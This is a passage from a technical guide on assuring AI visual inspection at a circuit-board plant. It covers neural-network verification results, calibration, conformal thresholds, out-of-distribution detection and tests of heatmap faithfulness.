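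These shares also do not predict how many of a plant's own photographs a tool could handle, because the benchmarks' designers often removed easy questions. A test on all 10,000 standard test photographs in a ten-class dataset gives a more useful figure, though it used networks trained to make proofs easier. When each pixel could change by up to two of 255 brightness levels, one network classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would stay correct. The tool ran out of time on 6.6%, even with 1,000 seconds for each photograph. A network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of eight brightness levels classified only 57.2% correctly, and the proven share was 35.5%.

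### An aviation example

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied three networks that use a series of sensor readings to estimate how much life a mechanical component has left. Such estimates could let an airline replace parts when they wear out rather than on a fixed schedule.

The company asked whether the estimate stays stable when between two and 16 readings vary by 5% to 40%, whether it moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%, and whether it stays within a given range whenever the readings stay within theirs. Seven of the competition's tools answered all 62 questions, proving that the property held in 45 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 17. An engineer can check whether the readings in each counterexample could occur in flight, then retrain the network or restrict its use. The benchmark represents a realistic future use, not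 a system already in service.

Verification of the collision-advice networks, which recommend turns based on five numbers describing the positions and movements of aircraft, has improved rapidly. Early runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

### How far to trust a verifier

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition winner gave one wrong answer in the main track, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but people can discover a false proof only if they find a counterexample or already know the right answer.

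On the image-transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the winner reported 123. ACT may use a better method for these networks, but the designers had removed most questions with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. A buyer can reduce the risk of accepting a false proof by asking for the same result from two independently written tools. The competition's organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

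Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the installed network rounds at every step, so a result very close to the boundary may differ between computers. A proof with a margin well above the rounding error is safer than one that barely succeeds. A proof also applies to only one version of the network, so retraining or compressing the network requires a new proof.

### Does the region resemble a real change?

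The main objection to these proofs is that inputs in a factory change because lamps age and bearings wear, not because each pixel shifts independently by two brightness levels. Windmann and colleagues prefer realistic stress tests because formal guarantees often don't show which real-world changes a model can tolerate. They also criticise standards such as 24029-2 for emphasising worst-case guarantees that don't suit typical industrial uses.

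Simple regions around a photograph are poorly suited to testing robustness to changes in lighting. When a lamp dims to 80%, a pixel with a brightness of 200 drops to 160. To include the dimmed version, a box around the original photograph must let that pixel change by 40 levels. The box then also includes photographs with arbitrary patterns of the same strength, some of which could hide a real defect or create a false one. The correct verdict would change within the region, so a good network should fail the test. Randomized smoothing has the same difficulty. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, a radius of 0.25 permits a uniform change of only 0.0025 per pixel, less than one brightness level. Dimming a mid-grey image by a fifth changes each pixel by 40 times that amount.

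The best reply is to define the region by the physical change. Dimming has one parameter, the brightness b, so the region can be a line instead of a box. In the small network above, a lamp that dims by up to half gives x₁ = b and x₂ = 0.5b for b from 0.5 to 1. The score never falls below 0.25 along this line. The smallest box that contains the line also includes the point x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, where the score is zero, so the property is false for the box even though it holds for every photograph that dimming could produce.

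In practice, engineers verify the network together with a function that turns physical parameters into its input image. One competition benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The property requires the steering output to stay close to that of a simpler linear model. Nine tools solved all 60 questions, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one. Another benchmark uses a learned image generator to slant handwritten digits. Six tools solved all 72 of its questions, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples.

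These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot reproduce the dark corners that an ageing lamp causes, the proof does not cover them. The range of physical changes covered can also be tiny. In a benchmark on camera movement, the winner solved 99 of 100 questions and found 93 proofs, but the movements were on the order of ten micrometres or 0.00025 degrees. Vibration in a factory could easily exceed that.

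The objection is weaker when the inputs are physical measurements. A box that allows a temperature reading to be wrong by up to 2°C directly describes a sensor's tolerance. Bearing wear is still difficult to describe because it changes the whole vibration signal, and an engineer would need a model of those changes to define the range of inputs the proof must cover. Without that model, recordings from worn bearings are better evidence than a proof about small independent changes.

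### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks

The standard also allows proofs about changes other than boxes of pixels, such as a proof that a car in a photograph will still be recognised after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. ISO/IEC require clearly defined attributes for the domain, the set of possible inputs, and recommend setting limits on those attributes in the robustness specification. For the board plant, an attribute could be lamp brightness, with limits of 80% and 100%.

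To prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs, engineers must state a stability property, which describes how constant the output stays as the inputs vary over the domain. The stability criterion must specify at least the input values, the output values and the expected property, and it must hold throughout the domain, not just on a set of examples. Comparisons between networks must use the same task, domain and objective. Otherwise, a supplier could claim to have the more robust system after proving stability over a smaller region.

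ISO/IEC also distinguish local properties, which concern variations of one sample input, from global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. Global properties suit systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where every input has a physical meaning. Nobody can easily list the pixel values that make up every possible circuit board, so the plant will mostly obtain local proofs, which don't cover the next board. A local proof also doesn't establish that the verdict is correct. If the network misses a crack, the proof may show only that the network will miss the same crack under every lamp.

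A draft ISO/IEC specification, 42119-3, treats formal methods as a complement to testing, and the plant can combine the two. Suppose it photographs 149 randomly chosen defective boards from one board family on one line under new lamps. The system flags them all, and a verifier proves that the system would still flag each board at any brightness from 80% to 100%. By the no-miss rule, the plant then has 95% confidence that at least 98% of such boards would be flagged throughout that range. It no longer needs separate tests for the two lighting states, which halves the number of defective boards it has to collect. This result depends on the dimming formula matching the real lamps. The verifier must also finish every proof, because a board on which it runs out of time counts as a miss.

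## Making the system report when it is unsure

The plant's camera system will be wrong about some boards however carefully it is tested, and nobody can list those boards in advance. The plant can limit the harm if the system marks its doubtful verdicts so that a person can check them. In its draft annex, PIC/S asks manufacturers to consider an "undecided" output for this purpose. According to QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22*, manufacturers would also have to log confidence scores. These scores are useful only if the plant knows what they mean.

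### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For 1,000 verdicts, the calculation might look like this (all figures invented):

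| Average confidence in the bin | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 776 | 97% | 2 points |
| 75% | 150 | 96 | 64% | 11 points |
| 55% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 11 + 0.05 × 5, or 3.5 points. But if an engineer puts all 1,000 verdicts into one bin, the average confidence is 90.0%, the accuracy is 89.7%, and the ECE falls to 0.3 points, because the first row's error cancels most of the others. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) warns that binned estimates are biased and sensitive to how the bins are chosen, and that no other estimator can avoid the problem without assumptions about the data. A supplier who quotes an ECE should therefore also show the bins.

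Two older measures, the Brier score and log loss, need no bins. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability of a defect and the outcome (1 for a defective board, 0 for a good one). Log loss averages −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If a model gives a defective board a 1% chance of being defective, that board adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the log-loss total. At 0.01%, it adds 1.0 and 9.2. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a single item, perhaps one with a wrong label, can therefore dominate the result. Both measures also depend on the model's accuracy as well as its calibration.

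A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 1% of boards on the line are defective, a model that gave every board a 1% chance of being defective would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell any two boards apart. Calibration also goes out of date. If the share of defective boards rises to 3% and the defects look the same, a board that should have been given a 50% chance of being defective should now be given about 75%.

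Neural networks are often badly calibrated. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For example, a raw score of 4 in favour of "defective" converts to 98%, but to 88% if it is first divided by 2. Windmann and colleagues recommend choosing the constant on a separate calibration set. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) notes that temperature scaling can lower the ECE without changing accuracy. When there are only two verdicts, it also doesn't change how the boards rank by probability of being defective, so flagging the same number of boards will not catch more defects.

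A correction made under familiar conditions may not work under others. In *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026), researchers trained a model on an electric motor at loads of up to 30 newton-metres. With an unbalanced voltage supply, the model's accuracy was 100% and its ECE zero at 15 newton-metres. At 40 newton-metres, its accuracy was 37% and its ECE 54.5 points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence at that load was still about 92%. For a different fault at the same load, the accuracy was 84% and the ECE 8.5 points, so an engineer could not have predicted how badly the model would perform from the load alone.

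### Choosing which cases to hand over

A system that can abstain has to report both its coverage (the share of cases it decides by itself) and its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both.

At the board plant, a flag already sends a board to the inspector, so the system decides alone only when it passes a board. The three settings from the plant's early trials then give the following daily figures:

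| Detection and false-alarm rates | Boards sent to the inspector | Coverage | Defective boards passed | Accuracy of automatic passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 1% | 194 | 98% | 5 | 99.95% |
| 98% and 3% | 395 | 96% | 2 | 99.98% |
| 99% and 8% | 891 | 91% | 1 | 99.99% |

Accuracy barely changes because nearly all boards are good. A more useful chart plots defective boards passed against boards sent to the inspector, with a point for every possible threshold. The plant draws a vertical line at the inspector's limit of 400 boards and a horizontal line at the limit of two missed defects. Only the middle of the three settings is within both limits. If no threshold met both, the plant would need a better model or more inspectors. The plant should draw the chart with one set of boards and test the chosen threshold on another.

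A confidence threshold copied from elsewhere can waste most of the benefit of automation. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a surface-inspection system that sends every case with a confidence below 0.90 to a person. On 270 test items it sent 237, or 88%. The system made no errors on the other 33, but with so few items, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for such cases is about 9%. Both of the model's errors were among the 14 items with a confidence below 0.60. All 223 verdicts between 0.60 and 0.90 were correct, although their average confidence was only 0.80. The model was underconfident, and a much lower threshold might have been enough, but two errors are too few to determine where to set it.

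Another approach teaches a model to abstain during training. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, give the network an extra output for abstaining and train it to maximise

ln(k × probability given to the correct class + probability given to abstaining)

A network scores ln k if it puts all its probability on the correct class, zero if it abstains completely, and minus infinity if it puts all its probability on a wrong class. The value of k must provably lie between 1 and the number of classes, because the best policy is always to abstain when k is below that range and never to abstain when k is above it.

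On simulated solder defects, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 98.2% when the network abstained on just under 10% of cases. On a harder version with more overlap between classes, it rose only from 87.6% to 89.9%. With 100 abstentions per 1,000 items, wrong automatic verdicts would fall from 49 to about 16 in the first case and from 124 to about 91 in the second, a reduction of about 33 each time. Butt and colleagues also report a gain from 94.7% to 97.2% on real data, but that task was sorting incident reports by severity, not inspecting products.

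*Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Chu and Chung, 2026) describes a wafer inspection system with a third option besides deciding alone and sending the wafer for full review. It can name two possible defect patterns when its confidence is below 0.95 and the two are known to look alike. The system decided 94.2% of wafers alone, with 99.75% accuracy, named two patterns for 1.9% and sent 3.8% for full review. However, about 85% of the test wafers had no defect pattern, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well the system handles rarer defects.

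Chu and Chung estimate the benefit with a cost model in which a full review costs 1, a choice between two patterns costs 0.2 and a wrong automatic verdict costs 10. The average cost per wafer is 0.0656, 19% less than the 0.0810 for sending every doubtful wafer for full review. But the model includes no cost for pairs in which neither pattern is correct, which were 4.8% of the total. If each of those also led to an error costing 10, the saving would shrink to about 7.5%.

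All these calculations assume that people do well on the cases the system hands over to them. Those cases may be hard for people too, so a plant has to test how its operators handle them.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction can use any score, calibrated or not, to set a threshold with a stated error limit. Suppose the board plant has 500 defective boards that were not used in training. The system gives each a defect score, and the plant wants new defective boards to score below the alarm threshold at most 2% of the time.

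Imagine adding the new board to the 500. If nothing distinguishes it from them, it is equally likely to take any of the 501 places when the plant sorts the scores. It falls below the tenth lowest calibration score only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so

P(miss) ≤ 10 / 501 = 1.996%

The plant therefore sets the threshold at the tenth lowest score and flags every board that scores at or above it. The eleventh lowest would give 11/501, or 2.2%, which is too high. In general, the threshold's position, counting from the lowest score, is α × (n + 1), rounded down, where n is the number of calibration boards and α is the tolerated miss rate. With 49 boards this is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the plant must use the lowest score. With 48, even the lowest score gives 1/49, or 2.04%, so with fewer than 49 boards the plant can guarantee the limit only by flagging every board.

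The argument works for bad models too. If the scores were random, the threshold would still limit misses to 2%, but the system would flag about 98% of the good boards. The plant can limit false alarms by calibrating on good boards in the same way, an approach that *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) describes for surface inspection. With 999 good boards and a limit of 3%, the system would flag only boards that score above the 30th highest. If this threshold is no higher than the one from the defective boards, any threshold from one to the other meets both limits. If it is higher, the model can't separate the two groups well enough to meet both limits, and it is natural to call boards that score between the thresholds "undecided".

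### What the guarantee covers

The derivation assumes that the new board is exchangeable with the calibration boards, meaning that every order of the 501 boards was equally likely. This assumption fails if the lamp has dimmed since calibration, or if the calibration boards come from the reject bin, which lacks the defects that inspectors overlook. Those defects would probably get low scores, so without them the plant would set the threshold too high.

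The guarantee also holds only on average over many repetitions of both calibration and testing, as *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. The plant calibrates once, and its 500 boards may happen to be unusually easy. About 90% of calibration sets of this size would give a threshold with a true miss rate between 1.1% and 3.1%, and about 46% would give a true miss rate above 2%.

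The plant asked for a stricter guarantee, with 95% confidence that the threshold it installs misses at most 2%. According to the binomial formula used for acceptance tests, the fifth lowest of the 500 scores would provide this. The stricter guarantee raises the minimum calibration set from 49 boards to 149, the same number as in the no-miss test. Here the plant sets the miss rate first and uses the boards to find the threshold, whereas a test checks the miss rate of a threshold already fixed. The fifth lowest score is safer than the tenth, but it will also flag more good boards.

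The average guarantee also does not protect each subgroup, since good results in the others can hide a weak one. Setting a separate threshold for each of the 12 subgroups would require at least 588 defective boards in total for the average guarantee, or 1,788 for 95% confidence in each subgroup.

*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) deals with defects that differ in frequency and severity. It notes that the usual method can meet its risk limit without ever catching a rare defect, while a separate threshold for a rare defect may be too cautious to be informative. As a compromise, it controls the average risk over subgroups, with extra weight on severe defects. This gives rare defects more influence, but the system can still perform badly on one subgroup.

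### Thresholds for changing conditions

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the mix of inputs. It weights each calibration board by the current share of its condition divided by that condition's share in the calibration set. Suppose 400 of the 500 calibration boards were inspected under new lamps and 100 under old ones, but defective boards now come equally from both. The weights are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for new lamps and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for old ones.

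The threshold is now the highest calibration score for which the new board and the calibration boards below that score make up at most 2% of the total weight. For a new board under an old lamp, the total weight is 502.5, so the limit is 10.05. The new board uses 2.5 of this, which leaves room for three calibration boards under old lamps. If the boards with the lowest scores were all under old lamps, the threshold moves from the tenth lowest score to the fourth lowest.

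This method requires the plant to know how common each condition is, and it assumes that defective boards under old lamps still score as they did during calibration. The plant can record lamp brightness directly, but for less obvious changes it would have to estimate the weights from the photographs, and errors in those estimates weaken the guarantee. Weighting can't help with a condition that is missing from the calibration set. The 500 weighted boards also give only about as much information as 320 unweighted ones.

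Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't require the plant to know what changed. It replaces the fixed 2% with a working limit a, which changes after every defective board:

new a = a + γ × (0.02 − m)

Here m is 1 if the system missed the board and 0 if it caught it, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ at 0.005, a miss lowers a from 2% to 1.51%, which moves the threshold to the seventh lowest score. It takes 49 catches to reverse the effect of one miss on a. If a falls to zero, the system flags every board until a recovers. Because a can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the miss rate stays close to 2% in the long run, whatever happens to the boards. After T defective boards, the observed miss rate is within 197/T of the target. This bound is loose, since it takes 20,000 defective boards, or 200 days, to narrow the margin to one percentage point.

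The method also needs every defective board to be identified, but the plant doesn't normally learn about the ones the system passes. If the method updated its working limit only from boards the inspector saw, every recorded defect would count as a catch. The limit would keep rising, the system would flag fewer boards, and the plant would miss more defects without noticing. To prevent this, the plant would need to run an electrical test on all the boards the system passes, or test a random sample of them and use an update rule designed for sampling.

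### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A different safeguard checks whether an input resembles the training data. The simplest detectors reject an input if the model's highest class probability is low. Others compare the network's internal features with those of familiar items, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest stored items or the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar items vary little. A detector called GRAM compares how features vary together in several layers of the network. A third group uses a separate model trained to reconstruct familiar images or estimate how likely an image is, and rejects images that the model reconstructs poorly or assigns a low probability.

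Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, compared 22 detectors on photographs from a prototype industrial sorting machine. They trained classifiers on four tasks, such as telling 12 types of wheat apart, and then showed them other foods, non-food items such as glass and stones, and images with simulated faults. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that four of the detectors let through when set to keep 99% of the familiar ones:

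| Detector | Other foods | Non-food items | Simulated faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 54.6% | 36.9% | 2.4% |
| Nearest stored items | 65.5% | 57.9% | 35.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.3% | 58.3% | 32.5% |
| Highest class probability | 87.8% | 82.5% | 79.7% |

GRAM was the best of the 22 methods but still let through more than a third of the non-food items, despite an AUROC of 94% on them. The classifiers were well calibrated on familiar items, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.4 and 4.8 points. Good calibration on the normal product is therefore no evidence that a model's confidence will drop when a foreign object appears.

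Even a 1% rejection rate for familiar items can create more work than an inspector can handle. At the board plant, it would send about 100 familiar boards a day to an inspector who already examines 395 and has time for only five more.

Stranger-looking items can be harder to detect. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors and found that most recognised unfamiliar marks better when the marks were similar in colour to the object the model was trained to examine. For metal nuts with ink on them, the nearest-item detector had an AUROC of 71% when the ink resembled the nut and 37% when it didn't, which is worse than guessing. Only 16 photographs showed inked nuts, but the pattern also appeared in thousands of skin images. In the skin images, some poorly detected ink colours also lowered the classifier's accuracy,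 by 20 points for purple and nine for black.

Anthony and colleagues attribute part of the effect to how familiar images vary. Differences in colour tended to lie along directions in which the features of familiar images already varied a lot, and measures such as the Mahalanobis distance give little weight to those directions. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. Varying the colours during training had mixed results.

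### Confident errors that no detector stops

A classifier has to divide 100% confidence among the classes it was trained on, and its confidence often grows as an input moves further from the boundary between them. Suppose the board model has learnt to classify shiny solder joints as good, and a typical good joint has a raw score of 4, or 98% confidence. Glare from a new lamp could double the score to 8 and raise the confidence to 99.97%, even if the glare hides a crack.

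The detector may pass this photograph because the features it compares come from a network that learnt to separate "good" from "defective". If representing glare didn't help the network separate the training boards, a photograph with glare can have almost the same features as an ordinary one, and no calculation on those features can then recover the difference. A detector that uses a separate model avoids this weakness, but it may overlook a small crack in an otherwise normal image. When a customer tightens its standards, the photographs don't change, so there is nothing unfamiliar to detect.

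The plant should therefore test the detector on unfamiliar cases of its own, such as a fourth board family, upside-down boards and photographs with glare, and report the results for each. Where the plant can measure a condition directly, a simple rule is more reliable than a learned detector. The system can read the board code and the lamp's brightness before it scores the photograph, and give no verdict if either is outside the stated operating conditions.

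## Checking whether an explanation shows what drove the output

A model can classify a photograph correctly and confidently using the wrong part of the image. Suppose inspectors at the board plant put a small sticker on each defective board before photographing it for the training set. A model could learn to flag stickers, do very well on held-out photographs of boards with stickers, and then miss most defects on the line, where no board has a sticker yet. An explanation, such as a heatmap that colours the pixels that mattered most, could reveal this before the plant installs the system, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what drove the model's output.

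### What the explanation is for

Engineers looking for a false clue like the sticker need an explanation that shows what the model relied on, even when the model is wrong. They can test an explanation method by training a model on boards with stickers and checking whether colleagues who don't know about the stickers discover them from the explanations.

An engineer diagnosing a fault wants a cause that someone can fix. If an explanation attributes the system's verdict to glare on one joint, photographing the same board without the glare should change the verdict. An explanation for inspectors deciding whether to overrule the system should help them judge the board better than they would without it, which only a trial with inspectors can show.

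These uses can conflict. If the model flags a cracked board because of its sticker, a faithful heatmap highlights the sticker. A heatmap that highlighted the crack would help the inspector more, but it would hide the model's fault from the engineer.

### How the common methods work

The simplest explanations use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. The small network from the section on proofs shows how this works:

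score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For the board with x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, the score is 0.25. Near that board, the score equals 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂. By this measure, x₂ matters three times as much as x₁.

SHAP, a popular method for sensor readings and other tabular data, divides the difference between a score and a baseline score among the inputs. It switches the inputs from their baseline values to their real ones in every possible order and averages the change that each one brings. Suppose the baseline is zero for both inputs, which gives a score of 0:

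- If x₁ goes first, it raises the score to 1, and x₂ then lowers it to 0.25.
- If x₂ goes first, the score stays at 0, and x₁ then raises it to 0.25.

On average, x₁ contributes (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625 and x₂ contributes (−0.75 + 0) / 2 = −0.375. The two add up to the score of 0.25, and x₁ now matters more. But if the baseline is a typical good board with both inputs at 0.8, which scores −0.3, x₁ contributes 0.1 and x₂ contributes 0.45, so the ranking reverses even though the model and the board are the same. All these figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a SHAP value means little without its baseline. The number of input combinations doubles with every added input and passes a million at 20 sensors, so software usually estimates SHAP values from a sample of them.

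Grad-CAM is a common choice for photographs. It uses the network's last layer that still has a spatial layout, which consists of many small grids that respond to different patterns. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the verdict's score over each grid, uses these averages as weights, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive values. Software then stretches the result to the size of the photograph, which can make a very coarse grid look smooth and detailed.

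Vision transformers cut a photograph into patches and use attention weights to pass information between them. Attention rollout combines the weights from all layers into a map that estimates how much each patch contributes to the final classification step. The map is the same whichever class an engineer wants to explain.

RISE needs no access to the network's internal numbers. It covers random parts of the photograph thousands of times, records the model's confidence in the verdict each time, and gives high values to pixels that were visible when confidence was high.

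Concept-based methods test whether a concept people can name, such as glare, affects the model's output. An engineer collects photographs with and without glare and finds the direction in the network's internal features that best separates the two groups. If moving a board's features in that direction raises its defect score, the model is sensitive to glare on that board. Repeating the calculation with random groups of photographs shows how large an effect can arise by chance. These methods can test only concepts someone has thought of, so they would miss the stickers if nobody suspected them.

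### The deletion test

The usual test of a heatmap removes the pixels it ranks highest and records how fast the model's confidence falls. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve:

deletion score = ∫₀¹ P(original verdict, with the top fraction f of pixels removed) df

A lower score is better because it means that the verdict depended on the highest-ranked pixels. Two heatmaps for the same photograph might give these results (all figures invented):

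| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, heatmap A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Confidence, heatmap B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 |

An insertion test instead starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

Both tests must replace the missing pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can affect the result. On a circuit board, a black patch might look like a missing component, so the model could remain confident that the board was defective even after the original evidence was removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the original version of the tests, in which deletion sets pixels to zero and insertion starts from a blurred copy. Blurring keeps the images closer to real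 photographs, according to *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025).

Deletion tests also differ in other details. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) replaces pixels with an average colour, starting with the least important, so a higher deletion score is better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that results depend on how many pixels the tester removes at once and on whether the curve shows the model's confidence in its own verdict or in the correct one. A buyer can therefore compare two suppliers' scores only if both used the same procedure.

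### An audit of heatmaps for wafer maps

In May 2026, Jia and colleagues published an audit of heatmaps meant to explain how neural networks classify wafer maps, which show the chips on a silicon wafer that failed testing. They trained four networks, three times each, to sort the maps into eight defect patterns and a class for wafers with no pattern. They then paired each network with a heatmap method suited to its structure. They used attention rollout for ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for ResNet18 and DenseNet121, which are conventional image networks, and for Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid.

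For each trained copy, they tested 198 wafer maps, 22 from every class. They removed pixels in 20 steps by setting them to zero, the value of the background around the wafer. They then repeated the test on one copy of each network with pixels in random order, with RISE, and with blurred pixels instead of blank ones:

| Network and its own method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion score, own method | Random order | RISE | Own method, pixels blurred |
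|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Attention rollout scored 0.211, and Grad-CAM scored 0.432 to 0.525. On the two most accurate networks, Grad-CAM was no better than removing pixels at random. The ResNet18 heatmaps showed nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for every wafer, whatever the defect. When Jia and colleagues laid a heatmap over its wafer, the defect showed through and made the map look more informative than it was.

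The ranking stayed the same on 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly, so ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy doesn't explain the gap between rollout and Grad-CAM. The network itself doesn't explain it either, because Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, about the same as a random order. The abstract gives the gap between rollout and every Grad-CAM pairing as more than 1.1 standard deviations, but for Swin-Tiny it is about 0.95.

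RISE scored about 0.1 on all four networks, so a plant can get a heatmap that does well on this test without giving up ten points of accuracy. But the comparison favours RISE, because RISE finds important pixels by blanking parts of the image, much as the deletion test does. It also takes 4,000 runs of the network per image, or about 1.6 million runs a day for the 395 boards that the board plant flags, so it suits an audit of a sample better than routine use.

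Blurring moved ResNet18 from third place to first and ViT-Tiny from first to third, just ahead of Swin-Tiny. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves part of the pattern visible, which penalises heatmaps that locate the cluster precisely. This explanation is plausible. Blanking is a reasonable choice for wafer maps, where zero already means "no chip here", but few factory photographs have an equivalent blank value.

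The results also changed with the product. Jia and colleagues trained each network once on MVTec AD photographs to separate good items from defective ones. Of the networks' own methods, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best score (0.413) and attention rollout had the worst (0.770). RISE scored between 0.66 and 0.94, and did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used Grad-CAM. But attention rollout overlapped most with the real defects, so it might have been the most useful map for an inspector even though it was the least faithful of the networks' own methods by the deletion test.

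### What a rule about heatmaps should require

If a rule requires only a heatmap, a supplier could comply with one that highlights the same corner of every wafer. Reviewers doing the feature review in the draft annex could then approve a model based on heatmaps that carry no information about its decisions. A more useful rule would require the supplier to show that replacing pixels in the heatmap's order of importance changes the model's output faster than replacing them in random order. The supplier would have to run this test with at least two kinds of replacement, on the plant's own products and the model version the plant will install.

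At the board plant, an engineer can replace the highlighted joint in the image with the same joint from a good board, photographed under the same light. This is better than blacking out or blurring the pixels because boards in the same family share a layout, so the edited image looks like a board the line could produce. If the score falls below the threshold, the joint drove the flag. If it doesn't, the model also responded to something else, perhaps a sticker. For comparison, the engineer can swap a randomly chosen joint on the same board.

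Deletion works less well for explaining why the system passed a board. On wafers with no defect pattern, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.87, probably because there was no single piece of evidence to remove. To investigate a missed crack, the engineer can paste the crack into photographs of several good boards and see where the system starts to detect it.

### Earlier checks with random weights

Before such audits, many researchers relied on a simpler check of whether heatmaps depend on the model at all, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared their heatmaps with those from networks trained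 on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both checks. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, hardly changed when the weights became random. Its pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. People had found these pictures convincing because they showed recognisable objects, but the pictures revealed little about what the network had learned.

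Researchers then started to use the check to rank methods, which it does badly. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients when they covered parts of the image, the opposite of its ranking in the check. One reason is that a common measure of similarity between two heatmaps A and B includes the factor

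(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated random noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The check counts this as a large change, so a method that produces noise passes easily.

Parts of a faithful heatmap may also rightly stay the same. If a network's early layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, random weights in later layers can't make the network respond to it, so the lake should stay dark in both heatmaps. Binder and colleagues also report that integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, fails the check if researchers ignore the sign of each pixel's contribution and passes if they keep it.

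Passing the check is therefore weak evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a network designed to show how much each patch contributes, and treats a large change under random weights as a sign that its maps show what the model uses, but noise would have changed as much. Grad-CAM passed in 2018 but did no better than chance on two of the wafer networks. Failing the check is more informative, because a heatmap that stays the same when every weight is randomized can't help anyone debug the model.

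### A shortcut that explanations revealed

Researchers call a model a "Clever Hans" when it gets the right answer from the wrong clue. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* traces the name to a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture and expression. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a case in product inspection.

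D2Neighbors compares a photograph with training photographs of good items, pixel by pixel, and bases its anomaly score on the squared distance to the nearest ones. On five kinds of item from MVTec AD, it had an average F1 score of 0.92, the same as PatchCore. Heatmaps showed that most of each anomaly score came from the real defect, but a noticeable part came from the background.

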